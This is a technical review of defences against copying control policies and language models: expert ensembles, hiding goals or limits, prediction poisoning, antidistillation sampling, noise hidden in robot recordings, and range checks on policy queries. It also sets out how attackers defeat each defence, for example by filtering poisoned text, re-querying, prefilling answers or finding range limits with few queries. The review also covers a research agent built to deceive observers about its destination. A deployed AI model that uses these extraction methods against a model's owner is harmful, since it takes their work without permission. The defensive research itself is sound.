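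Let t₁ be the copy's average number of steps to the goal from cell 1 (the same as from cell 3, by symmetry), and t₂ the average from cell 2. From cell 1, the copy reaches the goal in one step with probability 3/4 and otherwise lands in cell 2, so t₁ = 1 + t₂/4. From cell 2, it always lands next to the goal, so t₂ = 1 + t₁. Solving these equations gives t₁ = 5/3 and t₂ = 8/3. The average over the three starting cells is 2, the same as for the experts.

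Now suppose the anticlockwise expert stands still in cell 1 until a limit of 100 steps ends the episode. It then takes 100, 2 and 1 steps from the three cells, and the ensemble's average rises to 18.2. The recordings from cell 1 now contain 100 waits for every three clockwise moves. The copy therefore leaves cell 1 with a probability of only 3/103 per step, so leaving takes about 34 steps on average. It also often walks into cell 1 from cell 2. With the same 100-step limit, its episodes average 22.7 steps.

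This gap exists because the time limit hides how the wait would have ended. If the copy runs without a time limit, its average is the ensemble's average plus an extra term, which is the share of the ensemble's episodes that the limit cut off multiplied by the copy's average time from the states where they were cut off. In the ring, the limit cuts off one episode in six, so the copy averages 18.2 + 34.3/6 = 23.9 steps, or 22.7 when the 100-step limit also applies to it. If every ensemble episode reaches the goal, the extra term is zero, however many detours the experts take.

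One simple way for an attacker to close the gap is to give the copy a clock, so that its action depends on both the state and the number of steps since the start. *Markovian Policy*, a page of lecture notes from Tel Aviv University, proves that such a policy can match the original's distribution of states and actions at every step. Feinberg and Shwartz, in their *Introduction* to a handbook on Markov decision processes, use the name Derman–Strauch theorem for the result that replaces an arbitrary policy with one of this kind. Adding a clock requires more data, because the copy has to learn what to do in each state at each step.

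An even simpler way is to discard every recording that never reaches the goal. In the ring, this removes all the waits, and the copy averages 1.7 steps, fewer than either expert averaged even before the waiting began. The copy combines the clockwise expert's short route from cell 1 with the anticlockwise expert's short route from cell 3.

| Ring | Average steps, ensemble | Average steps, copy |
|---|---|---|
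| Both experts always move | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One expert waits in cell 1 | 18.2 | 22.7 |
| Same, copy has a clock | 18.2 | 18.2 |
| Same, attacker discards unfinished episodes | 18.2 | 1.7 |

### How much of the published gap waiting can explain

The same reasoning limits how large the gap on the 10×10 grid could be in real episodes. No cell is more than 18 steps from the goal, so an episode that reaches the 100-step limit takes at least 82 more steps than necessary. The ensemble averages about 7 steps more than the shortest routes, so at most about 9% of its episodes can end without reaching the goal. Each unfinished episode adds at most 100 steps to the copy's total, so an exact copy would average at most about 25 steps under the 100-step limit, whereas Zhan and colleagues report 44.

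Much of the difference probably comes from how they calculated the averages. They solved equations for the expected number of steps from each cell, as if episodes had no limit, instead of timing the policies over real episodes. Then they replaced every result above 100 with 100. They also added noise of one in a billion so that even a policy that gets stuck has a finite expected time.

This calculation gives rare mishaps a lot of weight. Suppose a copy reaches the goal in 10 steps in 999 out of 1,000 episodes and gets stuck for 100,000 steps in the other. It averages about 10 steps if episodes are limited to 100 steps, but its expected time without a limit is 110 steps, which the calculation counts as 100. By contrast, if an expert stands still forever in a cell where it sometimes starts but which it never enters from elsewhere, this adds 100 steps for that starting cell and nothing for the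 others.

On this analysis, at least 19 steps of the 28-step gap between the ensemble and its copy come from the calculation method or from the copy not matching the recorded frequencies exactly. Waiting against the time limit can explain at most 9. A rerun that timed both policies in real episodes would show how much of the gap remains. It should also include an attacker who discards unfinished episodes, since an observer would probably suspect that a robot standing still beside its destination for 80 steps isn't worth copying.

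### Where an ensemble could still hurt a copy

The theorem is about averages, and a copy with the same average can still be less reliable. In the basic version of the ring, no expert needs more than three steps, but one in eight of the copy's episodes takes longer because the copy sometimes turns back. A customer who needs every delivery on time would notice. Zhan and colleagues suggest that an owner could train against a different measure of the copy's usefulness, and give the example of a robot too unpredictable to work near people. A measure of whole sequences, such as how often the robot reverses direction, could help the owner, but a different reward for each state and action wouldn't, because equal frequencies give equal returns under any such reward.

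The copy must also be able to represent the mixture. In a grid, this takes only five probabilities per cell. Mixtures of continuous actions, such as steering angles, are harder to represent. If half the recordings pass a table on the left and half on the right, a copy that outputs the average steering angle drives into the table. Zhan and colleagues note that policies for continuous actions typically use a Gaussian, a bell curve around a single preferred action, which has the same weakness. They left continuous tasks out of their experiments partly because they would have had to assume how the attacker's copy represents its actions. An attacker would mostly avoid the problem by training a diffusion policy, which can represent several distinct actions for the same state.

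Finally, the theorem assumes unlimited recordings. Experts that contradict each other may well increase the number of recordings an attacker needs, as other kinds of randomness do, but Zhan and colleagues didn't measure this. They cloned from a million steps on a grid with 99 starting cells, or about 10,000 steps per cell.

### Observers with memory

The defence relies on the observer not knowing which expert is in control, but a few seconds of recorded behaviour may reveal this. If the robot has just gone left around the table, the expert that goes left is in control. A copy with memory can use the episode so far to estimate which expert it is imitating and continue in the same way. In the ring, the copy only has to remember its last move. If it keeps going in the direction it started in, it never needs more than three steps.

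Zhan and colleagues tried to train an ensemble against such an observer. They gave the simulated copy a small recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, to estimate which expert was in control from the states visited so far. In these preliminary tests, training produced experts that were either optimal or too impaired to be useful, and in both cases the copy performed about as well as the ensemble. They give no figures, but they accept that an observer with a powerful enough copy should be able to imitate any policy, and that even the worst-case experts can do little to prevent it.

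An attacker can easily add this kind of memory, because any continuous recording contains the history and recurrent networks are standard tools. Chen and colleagues used a recurrent network to identify the algorithm behind a CartPole controller, which seems harder than telling apart two experts that walk in different directions. Action chunking should also help, because a copy that outputs several actions at once can't switch experts partway through them. The owner could make the current expert harder to identify by switching more often within an episode. But the frequency theorem also applies to more frequent switching, and with a switch at every step the ensemble becomes ordinary independent noise.

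### Hiding the probabilities

Several other methods limit what an observer can learn, without trying to make a copy fail. They differ in what they hide. *Least Inferable Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2018) hides the probabilities with which a randomised policy chooses its moves. A robot must reach a goal with at least a given probability, while a passive observer records its moves in some of the states and estimates how likely each move is in those states.

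They measure what one observed move reveals with a quantity based on Fisher information, which describes how precisely a sample determines an unknown number. If the next states have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, one observation reveals

1 / Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ).

The information per visit is 2 for two equally likely moves, 5.6 for a 90–10 split, and infinite for a move that the robot always makes, because a single observation reveals that move. The total is the sum over all observed states of the information per visit times the expected number of visits. Karabag and colleagues minimise this total subject to the robot reaching its goal. The problem is convex, so standard software can reliably find the best solution, and solving it took about half a second on a map with four regions of 20×20 cells.

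The robot has to randomise its moves without taking unnecessary steps, because every extra step gives the observer another sample. Karabag and colleagues compared their policy with one that makes the robot's whole path as unpredictable as possible. With a budget of 60 or 120 steps, a robot following the second policy roamed the grid and visited the observed states so often that the observer could estimate the policy's probabilities well. With a budget of 15 steps, the two policies behaved similarly.

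On the large map, with nearly all states visible, the observer saw about 82 moves per trip. The robot randomised only among moves that led towards the goal, and it always left a region by the same bridge, so its overall route was easy to predict. When Karabag and colleagues added a penalty for predictable exits, the robot varied its bridges, but observed moves rose to 98 per trip and total information rose by 18%.

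Making a robot's move probabilities hard to estimate can help keep a patrol schedule secret. It does little against copying, because these probabilities hardly affect performance. If two routes to the goal are equally short, a copy that takes the left one 40% of the time instead of 50% performs just as well. Since the robot randomises only among useful moves, the attacker can also learn from the recordings which moves are useful. The estimation error shrinks as the attacker records more trips, and Karabag and colleagues assume that the policy doesn't change between trips.

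### Hiding the limits

Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a more active observer. Inverse reinforcement learning usually infers what an agent wants from what it does. Here the adversary already knows what the agent wants, because it sends probes that determine the agent's utility function, the quantity the agent tries to maximise. It tries to infer the agent's budget, a constraint on which responses the agent can choose. In their example, a radar adapts its waveform to a target, while the target tries to infer the radar's limits from its responses.

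The adversary's method comes from economics, where researchers infer a shopper's preferences from purchases at different prices. Each response rules out the budgets under which a better response would have been available. A set of inequalities tests whether a candidate budget is consistent with all responses, and the *margin* measures by how much it passes. The adversary has more confidence in a budget with a large margin, so the agent changes its responses to make its true budget pass only narrowly. A setting η between 0 and 1 controls how much the margin must shrink. With η = 0 the agent responds as usual, and with η = 1 its true budget no longer passes the test.

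The drawback is that the agent has to exceed or undercut its own spending limits, though the method finds the smallest deviations that achieve the chosen reduction. The radar, for instance, has to deliberately choose waveforms that worsen its signal quality. The masking may fail if the agent measures the adversary's probes inexactly, and Pattanayak and colleagues derive an upper limit on the probability of failure.

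An attacker doesn't need to know the budget to copy the policy. The attacker already has the probes and responses that behaviour cloning needs, and a copy trained on them would give the same slightly altered responses to similar probes. Not knowing the budget would matter more if the attacker wanted to predict the response to a very different probe. The masking might make that prediction worse, but Pattanayak and colleagues designed it against one particular test, not against a neural network trained on the responses.

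### Hiding the goal

In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) hide an agent's real reward function from an observer who knows the list of possible ones. For a vehicle that could be heading to any of three destinations, the list might have one reward function for each. The agent has already learned Q-values for every reward function on the list, and Liu and colleagues give it two ways of using them.

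In the *ambiguity model*, the agent considers only actions that bring it closer to its real goal and picks the one that leaves the observer most uncertain. To estimate what the observer believes, it calculates, for each destination, the total Q-value lost by the actions so far. A destination seems likely if the route so far has been nearly optimal for it. The agent ignores false destinations once they become implausible. In the *irrationality model*, the agent mixes honest behaviour with behaviour that makes little sense for any goal.

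Liu and colleagues tested both models against a simple goal-recognition program and 69 people who knew the agent might be deceiving them. The program and the people identified the real destination less reliably than they did with an honest agent. The irrationality model deceived them more but earned less reward. The destination became clearer as the trip went on with both models, as it did with the honest agent.

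Hibbard, Savas and colleagues (2019), in *Minimizing the Information Leakage Regarding High-Level Task Specifications*, hide a task similarly by making the robot complete every task on the observer's list about equally often. A robot that only has to deliver supplies to location C also travels to A and B. If it must reach C almost every time, it must also reach A and B almost every time, which can add two visits to each trip. Their exact method also needs much more computation as the list gets longer, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of tasks.

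These methods are useful when the observer would act on what it learns, for example by blocking the road to C, before the trip ends. *Non-Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) models this as a game between a network intruder who knows which computers are worth attacking and a defender who has to guess which ones while protecting them. The intruder benefits from hiding its intent only because the defender uses its guess to choose its next move.

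A copier has no such deadline and can wait until the trip ends. Liu and colleagues distinguish their problem from preventing imitation, because they aim to deceive an observer during a single run, whereas imitation usually draws on many runs. A copier also doesn't need to know the goal to reach it. A clone of Hibbard and colleagues' delivery robot would visit A, B and C, including the one that matters, as often as the original does. It would also waste the same time on detours, unless the attacker found out which visits were unnecessary.

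Hiding the goal would hinder an attacker more if the destination changed from trip to trip and the owner entered it secretly. A plain clone of the vehicle would go to each destination about as often as the original but couldn't go to a particular one on request. The attacker could fix this by labelling each recording with where the trip ended and training a copy that takes the destination as an input.

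## Can a small perturbation spoil training but not use?

If the noise is chosen without considering how the attacker's network learns, the attacker mostly just needs more data. The policy's owner could instead calculate which small changes to the outputs would most harm a network trained on them and least harm someone who only uses them. Researchers developed this idea for image classifiers, then for language models, and in 2026 for recorded robot demonstrations.

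### Turning the copy's training step

Many classifiers return a probability for every class. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019), in *Prediction Poisoning*, alter these probabilities before the attacker sees them. They aim at the gradient, the direction in which a training step changes the copy's weights. With the usual loss, one image moves the weights in the direction

Σₖ ỹₖ gₖ,

where ỹₖ is the probability returned for class k, and gₖ is the direction that makes the copy rate class k as more likely for this image. The owner picks the ỹₖ that turn this sum as far as possible from the honest direction, Σₖ yₖ gₖ. A budget ε limits the total change, Σₖ |ỹₖ − yₖ|, which can never exceed 2.

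The owner doesn't know the copy's weights, so they have to calculate gₖ on a stand-in network. An untrained network with random weights worked best. The program tries giving each class a probability of 1, keeps the answer that turns the direction furthest, and blends it into the true answer as far as the budget allows.

Orekondy and colleagues defended six image classifiers against attackers with 50,000 queries each. On handwritten digits, the defense reduced the accuracy of the strongest attack's copy from 99.1% to 69.8%, while the owner's model lost less than one percentage point. On bird species, the copy's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 41.9%, and the owner's model lost 2 points. Sending the same image repeatedly didn't help the attacker, because the perturbation isn't random and so doesn't average out.

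The perturbations turned the training steps less than these results suggest. On one dataset, at settings that kept the classifier usable, the average angle was about 25 degrees, which slows learning but doesn't reverse it. Much of the damage probably came from wrong labels. The strongest attack queried images unrelated to the classifier's task. With ε = 0.95, the owner can move almost half of the probability to another class. The right class still ranks first on a typical test image, where the classifier is 99% sure, but another class overtakes the top class on an unrelated image where it has only 50%.

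Results from a variant that never changes the top class support this explanation. Attackers who discarded the probabilities and trained only on the top class recovered up to the full accuracy of an undefended copy. Against the version that may change the top class, the same method left the copy 9 points short of that accuracy.

Perturbations calculated separately for each image can also cancel out, because they may push the copy's weights in opposite directions. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) proposes coordinating them so that they all push the weights in the same direction.

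### Why a single action leaves little room

A CartPole controller that returns only "left" or "right" has no probabilities to perturb, so its owner can return only the true action or the opposite one. Written as probabilities, these two answers are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the distance between them is 2, the largest possible. The attacker is already training on the top choice alone, the approach that defeated the milder variant for classifiers.

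An owner could still limit the loss in performance by choosing swaps from CRoP's list of nearly equal actions, and could use a stand-in copy to find which of those swaps harms training most. Continuous actions give the owner more options, such as shifting a steering angle by one degree.

But as with random noise, a copy that fits the altered actions exactly earns the same return as the owner's machine. It does worse only where it fits them badly, because the attacker has too little data or too small a network, or has queried states that don't occur in practice.

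### Poisoned reasoning in language models

A language model's answer often includes a long chain of reasoning, and much of that text can change without making the final result wrong. The model's owner therefore has far more room to perturb outputs than the owner of a controller does. Distillation trains a smaller *student* model on the text of a larger *teacher*. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) changes how the teacher samples words so that its text becomes poor training material.

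A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. The owner doesn't know the attacker's student and uses a small *proxy* model in its place. Before deployment, the owner calculates which change to the proxy's weights would most increase its error on a benchmark, such as a set of mathematics problems, and saves a second proxy with a small step of size ε in that direction. While the teacher writes, both proxies rate every possible next token, giving each one a score:

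Δ = (log p_worse − log p_proxy) / ε.

The teacher then picks each token with a probability proportional to

exp(log p_teacher / τ + λΔ),

where τ is the sampling temperature and λ sets the strength of the defence. Tokens that the worsened proxy finds likelier get a bonus. To a first approximation, Δ also measures how much one training step on that token would raise the proxy's error, because both quantities are the same product of two gradients. The owner therefore needs only two extra passes through the small model per token, not a separate gradient for every token in the vocabulary.

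The teacher still got 70% of mathematics problems right when students trained on its text did worse than before training. Raising the temperature enough to do the same harm would have lowered the teacher's accuracy to 20%.

The text is visibly worse, though. In one example at about 71% teacher accuracy, the reasoning about a painter's sales begins by repeating the word "fiber", then includes a refusal to do sales calculations before reaching the correct solution. A controller has no comparable intermediate output, because the machine executes every action the controller issues.

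### What attackers won back

Savani and colleagues tested students that train on every text exactly as they receive it. The student in *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how much a training step on each text would reduce the error on a separate set of problems, and gives useful texts exponentially more weight. Texts full of repeated words get very little weight.

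They also propose Product-of-Experts, a defence that needs less computation, in which the teacher picks each token from a blend of its own probabilities and the proxy's. This suppresses text to which the teacher assigns a much higher probability than the proxy does, on the assumption that such text teaches the most. The table gives the share of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

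| Defence | Teacher | Ordinary student | Student that reweights | Generation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1.0× |
| Antidistillation sampling | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Product-of-Experts | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Antidistillation sampling lowers the teacher's and the reweighting student's scores by 5 points each. In this test, the student only reweighted text it already had, without requesting more.

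Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, used even simpler methods on the same problems. Deleting repetitive passages before training was enough to make the student better than an untrained one at every setting that left the teacher with at least 70% accuracy. They then allowed twice as many queries, asking again whenever the teacher's answer was wrong, and the student recovered almost all of the lost accuracy at the three mildest settings. They point out that honest users of a degraded model would also have to ask again. Some services let the client write the beginning of the model's answer, and starting every answer with "First" added about 5 more points.

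Attackers can also keep training after distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) poisoned a teacher's text at three strengths, which reduced the teacher's own accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. Students of the two milder versions did worse than normal at first. After reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, they were almost as good as a student of the unpoisoned teacher and better than a model trained without a teacher. Only the strongest poisoning did lasting damage to students, but it also made the teacher useless to customers.

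The student in that experiment had only half a billion parameters, so the result may not hold for large models. But further training is not unusual for control policies, and Behzadan and Hsu's attack already included it in 2019.

Newer defences mostly try to reduce the computation that poisoning needs or make it harder to notice. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, found that antidistillation sampling sometimes switches languages in the middle of an English problem. They train a small add-on to the teacher in advance, so that no proxy has to run while the teacher generates text. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) targets the few sentences that the rest of the reasoning depends on most. The method in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the text after the teacher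 has finished, so the teacher's own accuracy is unchanged. Javaheri and colleagues expect any defence to fail if an attacker can still reconstruct the approximate reasoning from the released output.

### Hiding the answer in the picture

An owner who can alter the *inputs* in the training data can harm even a copy that fits the data perfectly, because the copy will later receive unaltered inputs. *Benchmarking Without Teaching* (2026) uses this effect in a method called MUTE, the closest robotic counterpart to the defences above. MUTE protects published recordings of a robot at work, not a running policy.

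Each recorded moment contains camera images, the robot's joint positions, a written instruction and the actions that followed. The owner wants other people to test existing policies on the recordings, by comparing predicted actions with the recorded ones, but doesn't want anyone to train a new policy on them. MUTE adds faint noise to the images, changing each colour value by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255, and leaves the other data unchanged.

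The noise encodes the recorded actions. A network in training can therefore predict the right action from the noise without learning to interpret the scene. Its training error falls as usual, but on a real robot the noise is missing, so the network has no basis for choosing an action.

A small linear model in the paper explains why a learner would take this shortcut. Suppose the correct action y varies with a variance of 1, and the learner has two clues to it. The scene gives y plus an error with variance σ₁², and the noise pattern gives y plus an error with variance σ₂². The best linear prediction gives the scene a weight of

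β₁ = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + σ₁²σ₂²).

With σ₁² = 0.25 and σ₂² = 0.01, the learner gives the scene a weight of only 0.04 and the noise pattern a weight of 0.95. Its mean squared error on clean images is then 0.93, hardly better than always predicting the average action. If it had trained without the noise pattern, it would have given the scene a weight of 0.8 and reached an error of 0.20. The learner picks up less from the scene as the hidden noise pattern becomes more reliable.

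### Encoding actions as patterns

Earlier methods of this kind were designed for classifiers and could give each class its own noise pattern. Robot actions are continuous, and modern policies predict many of them at once. In the simulated robot-arm tasks of the LIBERO benchmark, each image comes with a window of 50 actions of 7 numbers each. MUTE compresses these 350 numbers to 24:

1. It keeps the 7 numbers of the current action unchanged, so that a command such as closing the gripper doesn't get lost.
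2. It predicts the later actions from the current one by linear regression and subtracts the prediction, which leaves the part of the motion that the current action doesn't reveal.
3. It summarises this remainder by its 17 most important components.

Each of the 24 numbers controls the strength of one noise pattern, a square of 16×16 pixels. MUTE adds up the weighted patterns and repeats the resulting square across parts of the image, clipping any value that exceeds the limit. So images with similar action windows get similar noise.

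The patterns must be easy for a new policy to learn but have little effect on existing ones. Most new robot policies start from a *pretrained encoder*, a network that has already learned to turn images into useful features. MUTE measures how strongly a candidate pattern changes the output of such an encoder, and how strongly it changes the actions of *frozen* reference policies, which no longer learn. It then looks for patterns that maximise

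(encoder's response) / (reference policies' response + κ),

where the small constant κ prevents division by almost zero. This is a standard eigenvalue problem with an exact solution.

MUTE also limits the noise to the half of the image's squares to which the reference policies respond least. Policies respond mostly to a few places, while encoders respond more evenly across the image. In one example image, a quarter of the squares accounted for 93% of the reference policy's response but only 67% of the encoder's. Before release, the owner checks 2,048 images. The reference policies' error against the recorded actions may change by at most 2%, and the mean squared shift in their predictions may be at most 6% of that error. If either limit fails, the owner adjusts the settings and generates the noise again. Protecting about 53,000 moments took 69 minutes on one graphics processor.

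### What happened to policies trained on the recordings

In these experiments, the owner doesn't know which network the attacker will train. The attacker may use any training procedure but has no other demonstrations. The researchers trained SmolVLA, a small policy that takes images and written instructions, on clean and protected recordings and tested it in clean simulators. They also tried random noise and four older methods adapted from image classification. The table shows how often the trained policy completed its task.

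| Task set | Clean recordings | Random noise | Best of the five alternatives | MUTE | Change in reference error with MUTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 74.2% | 56.3% | 56.3% | 7.0% | 2.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 74.4% | 54.9% | 35.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 85.4% | 75.3% | 27.5% | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| Meta-World | 62.6% | 63.6% | 46.9% | 33.4% | 0.3% |
| RoboTwin | 78.4% | 72.5% | 57.3% | 17.0% | 0.1% |

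The trained policies relied on the hidden signal. On LIBERO-Spatial, a policy trained on the protected images had an error of 0.013 on those images and 0.742 on clean ones. A policy trained on clean images had an error of 0.024 on both sets.

In a separate test on LIBERO-Spatial, random noise of twice the strength left the trained policy's success rate at 73.8%, compared with 74.2% for clean recordings, but raised the frozen reference policy's error by 66%. It spoiled use but not training, which is the opposite of what the owner wants. Oddly, the weaker random noise in the table did more harm to training, reducing success to 56.3%. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so differences of this size may be due to chance. MUTE's effect on the LIBERO and RoboTwin tasks is much larger, but its 29-point effect on Meta-World is less certain. The effect also varied by task. On one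 of the ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks, the policy trained on protected recordings still succeeded 62% of the time, and on eight it never did.

The protection weakens when the attacker uses a different network. OpenVLA, a larger policy, reached 26% when trained on the protected LIBERO-Spatial recordings, compared with 73% when trained on clean ones. An owner may therefore be unable to rely on the 7% figure.

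The researchers also tested π₀, another widely used policy, on a real two-armed robot, with 100 demonstrations per task. When trained on clean recordings, the policy handed over a cup in 90% of trials and washed a dish in 60%, but when trained on protected recordings, it failed every trial of both tasks. In one dish-washing trial, it never lifted the dish or grasped the sponge.

### Removing the noise

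An attacker who suspects hidden noise can process the images before training. The researchers tried four simple operations on the protected LIBERO-Spatial recordings. Blurring the images raised the trained policy's success from 7.0% to 12.2%, and randomly varying them during training, as is routine, raised it to 10.2%. Converting them to grey raised it to 23.4%, because part of the noise was in the colours. Reducing each colour value to 8 levels raised it to 30.4%, still well below the 74.2% reached by training on clean recordings. An owner can design the noise to withstand a known operation. For example, a version of MUTE that varies only brightness held success at 0.0% after conversion to grey, but the researchers didn't test it against the reduction to 8 levels.

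They also didn't test the stronger methods they list from research on image classifiers. One is image compression such as JPEG, which discards detail that people hardly notice. Another is diffusion purification. The attacker adds random noise to each image, then uses an image generator trained on clean pictures to remove it, ideally along with the hidden pattern. The reduction to 8 levels is cruder than either method, yet it was the most successful of the four they tested, so the missing tests matter.

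MUTE's design may give an attacker another way to defeat it. The attacker has the recorded actions, and before clipping, the noise is a fixed linear function of them. The same square appears in about half of the positions in every image. An attacker who knows the method could try to estimate the 24 patterns by averaging over many squares and images, then subtract them. The paper doesn't report a test of this attack either.

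The assumption that the attacker has no other demonstrations is probably the weakest point. Robotics groups share large public collections, and an attacker with a similar robot can record a few dozen demonstrations. In the linear model, which gives only a rough idea of the effect, the same numbers as before yield an error on clean images that falls from 0.93 to 0.51 when a tenth of the training data is clean and to 0.35 when a fifth is clean, compared with 0.20 when all of it is clean. A neural network might do worse, because it could learn to use the noise where it is present and the scene only where the noise is absent. It would then learn little from the protected recordings beyond what it learns from the attacker's own data.

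### Who can use this

MUTE works only if the attacker trains on images that the owner was able to alter first. A company can use it to protect robot logs that it publishes, or recorded observations that its server returns along with the actions. The researchers advise owners to label such recordings, because someone who trains on them unknowingly may deploy an unreliable robot. However, a copier who sees the label also knows to look for clean data or try to remove the noise.

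The recordings must also contain enough values to hide a signal in. A 256×256 colour image contains almost 200,000 values, while a CartPole state contains only four. An owner could hide a signal only in the last digits of those four, which an attacker can round off.

An attacker with query access usually supplies the states and keeps the originals, so the owner can change only the policy's answers. An owner whose robot works in public can't control the images, because anyone can film it with their own camera and get pictures without the noise.

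## Can a policy server give false answers only to illegitimate queries?

A server that alters all its answers misleads honest clients as well as attackers. If it could recognise queries that no real machine would send, it could give false answers only to those. For example, a client with a walking robot sends joint angles and speeds that the robot has just measured. An attacker without the robot has to invent them, and many invented states can't occur in reality.

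*Stealthy Imitation* (Zhuang, Nicolae and Fritz, 2024) tests this idea on control policies. The paper is mainly about an attack, and the defence exploits a weakness in it.

### Searching for realistic states

The attacker has query access but no simulator, reward signal or recordings, and doesn't know what the inputs mean. An attacker querying an image model at least knows that colour values run from 0 to 255, but with sensor readings, one number might be an angle that never exceeds 0.2 and the next a speed of up to 10. Queries outside the real ranges only show how the policy behaves in states its machine never enters.

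The attacker starts by assuming that each reading follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, independently of the others. The attack then improves this guess in rounds:

1. Draw at least 100,000 states from the current guess and send them to the policy.
2. Train a copy on the answers by behaviour cloning.
3. Train a second network to tell the owner's actions from the copy's.
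4. Give each state s a weight r, which is large if the second network easily recognises the owner's action, and compute a new mean and variance for each reading:

μ′ = Σ r s / Σ r and σ′² = Σ r (s − μ′)² / Σ r.

The guess therefore moves towards states in which the copy imitates the policy badly. Zhuang and colleagues reason that a policy learns complicated behaviour for the states it encounters in training and behaves more simply elsewhere. To check this, they placed 600 guesses at various distances from the real states of three simulated robots. Copies made larger errors when the guess was closer to the real states, with rank correlations between error and distance of −0.78 to −0.84. After the search, the attacker returns to the guess where the policy was hardest to imitate and trains the final copy there with at least a million more queries.

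On Hopper, a one-legged robot with 11 readings, copies reached 98% of the original's return after 5 million queries, which a real controller running at 50 steps per second would send in 28 hours. On Walker2D, which has two legs and 17 readings, they reached 97% after 10 million. On HalfCheetah, which also has 17 readings, they reached only 64% after 50 million. All three percentages are averages over five runs.

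### Random actions outside the range

The owner knows the smallest and largest value that each reading took during training. Zhuang and colleagues propose a defence in which the server checks every query against these limits. If a reading is out of range, the server returns an action drawn uniformly from all possible actions. Otherwise it returns the true action, so honest clients always receive true actions as long as their machines stay within the limits.

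Refusing illegitimate queries would be simpler than giving false answers, but it would reveal the limits on legitimate readings. An attacker could raise one reading until the server refuses, then repeatedly halve the interval that contains the limit. Twenty halvings narrow the interval to about a millionth of its starting width, so finding the upper and lower limits of all 11 readings in a state would take about 440 queries.

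The table gives the copy's return ratio before the attack and after 50 million queries.

| Robot | Before any queries | After the attack, no defence | After the attack, random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 6% | 98% | 0% |
| Walker2D | 3% | 101% | 7% |
| HalfCheetah | 0% | 47% | 4% |

With the defence, the final copies were about as bad as a copy made without querying the policy. The undefended 47% on HalfCheetah is well below the five-run average of 64%, so results vary considerably between runs, but the drops are too large to be explained by that variation. Zhuang and colleagues also compared the attacker's guess with the real states using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. It fell by 75% to 83% without the defence and rose by 6% to 9% with it.

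Random answers probably work so well because they mislead the attacker's search, which favours the states that are hardest to imitate. A copy can't predict a random action, so the second network easily recognises the owner's answers to out-of-range states and gives those states large weights, which draw the search out of range. If nearly all answers are random, the weights are all similar and don't guide the search.

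An undefended policy can respond to strange states with actions at the limit of the allowed range, and the attack discards these answers before training the second network. The defence also gets around this filter, because its uniformly random actions almost never fall exactly on the limit.

### All readings have to be in range

A query gets a true answer only if all its readings are in range. Suppose each reading the attacker guesses has a 70% chance of being in range, as it does when the true limits lie about one standard deviation either side of the guessed mean. For Hopper's 11 readings, the chance that all are in range is 0.7¹¹, or about 2%. About 98% of the answers in the attacker's training data would then be random, even though most individual readings are in range.

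The next table shows how quickly this share falls as the number of readings grows, if the attacker draws each reading independently, as in this attack.

| Chance that one reading is in range | 4 readings (CartPole) | 11 readings (Hopper) | 17 readings (Walker2D, HalfCheetah) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66% | 31% | 17% |
| 70% | 24% | 2.0% | 0.23% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.05% | 0.0008% |

The same check therefore protects a robot with many sensors much more than it protects a CartPole controller. But the protection almost disappears once the attacker guesses well. If each reading is in range 99.9% of the time, about 99% of Hopper queries get true answers.

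### Attackers who already know the range

Someone who owns the machine can log its readings and send only realistic states. Others may find the range of those readings in a data sheet or a public simulator. Chen and colleagues ran their target in its normal environment, so all their states would have been in range. A passive observer sends no queries, so the server cannot give them false answers.

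An attacker needs only an approximate idea of the real states to copy a policy. Zhuang and colleagues trained copies on states drawn from several approximations of the real distribution. Even the crudest, a separate bell curve for each reading with the right mean and spread, produced successful copies. Small errors in the spread did less harm than errors in the mean. They conclude that owners should be wary of revealing which states their policies normally receive.

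An attacker's starting guess may also happen to be close to the real states. This happened when Zhuang and colleagues attacked other people's published policies for a simulated Panda robot arm. The usual guess left so little to search for that they deliberately moved it three standard deviations away. They didn't test the defence on this arm, but most queries from the usual guess would presumably have passed the range check. The same could happen with any server that expects the client to have already rescaled readings to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a common step when training neural networks. Rescaling on the server instead would at least make attackers discover the units for themselves.

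If the owner retrains the policy for the same environment, the attacker can also reuse the old estimate of its states. The defence comes too late if the owner introduces it after an attacker has found the range.

### Asking the same question twice

In these experiments, the policy always gives the same action for the same state, but the server draws a new random action for each false answer. An attacker can therefore send every state twice and discard it if the answers differ. With continuous actions, two random answers practically never agree, so the test makes almost no mistakes. With only two possible actions, as in CartPole, two random answers often agree by chance, but ten would all agree only once in 512 tries.

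This test can't recover the true action from a false answer because a uniformly random action, unlike one perturbed by CRoP's noise, is independent of the true one. Averaging many random actions only gives the middle of the scale. But the attacker can discard the false answers and keep the true ones, which the server gives for states in range. If 2% of states are in range, an attacker with 50 million queries can test 25 million states, at two queries each, and keep about 500,000 correct pairs of state and action.

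A more efficient attacker would use the test to find the limits, just as with refusals. If 2% of states are in range, finding the first one takes about 50 tries. The attacker then changes one reading at a time and sends each state twice. Finding 22 limits this way takes about 880 queries, so the whole search takes roughly a thousand, compared with the 50 million that failed in the experiment. The attacker could then run the original attack on in-range states only, where every answer is true.

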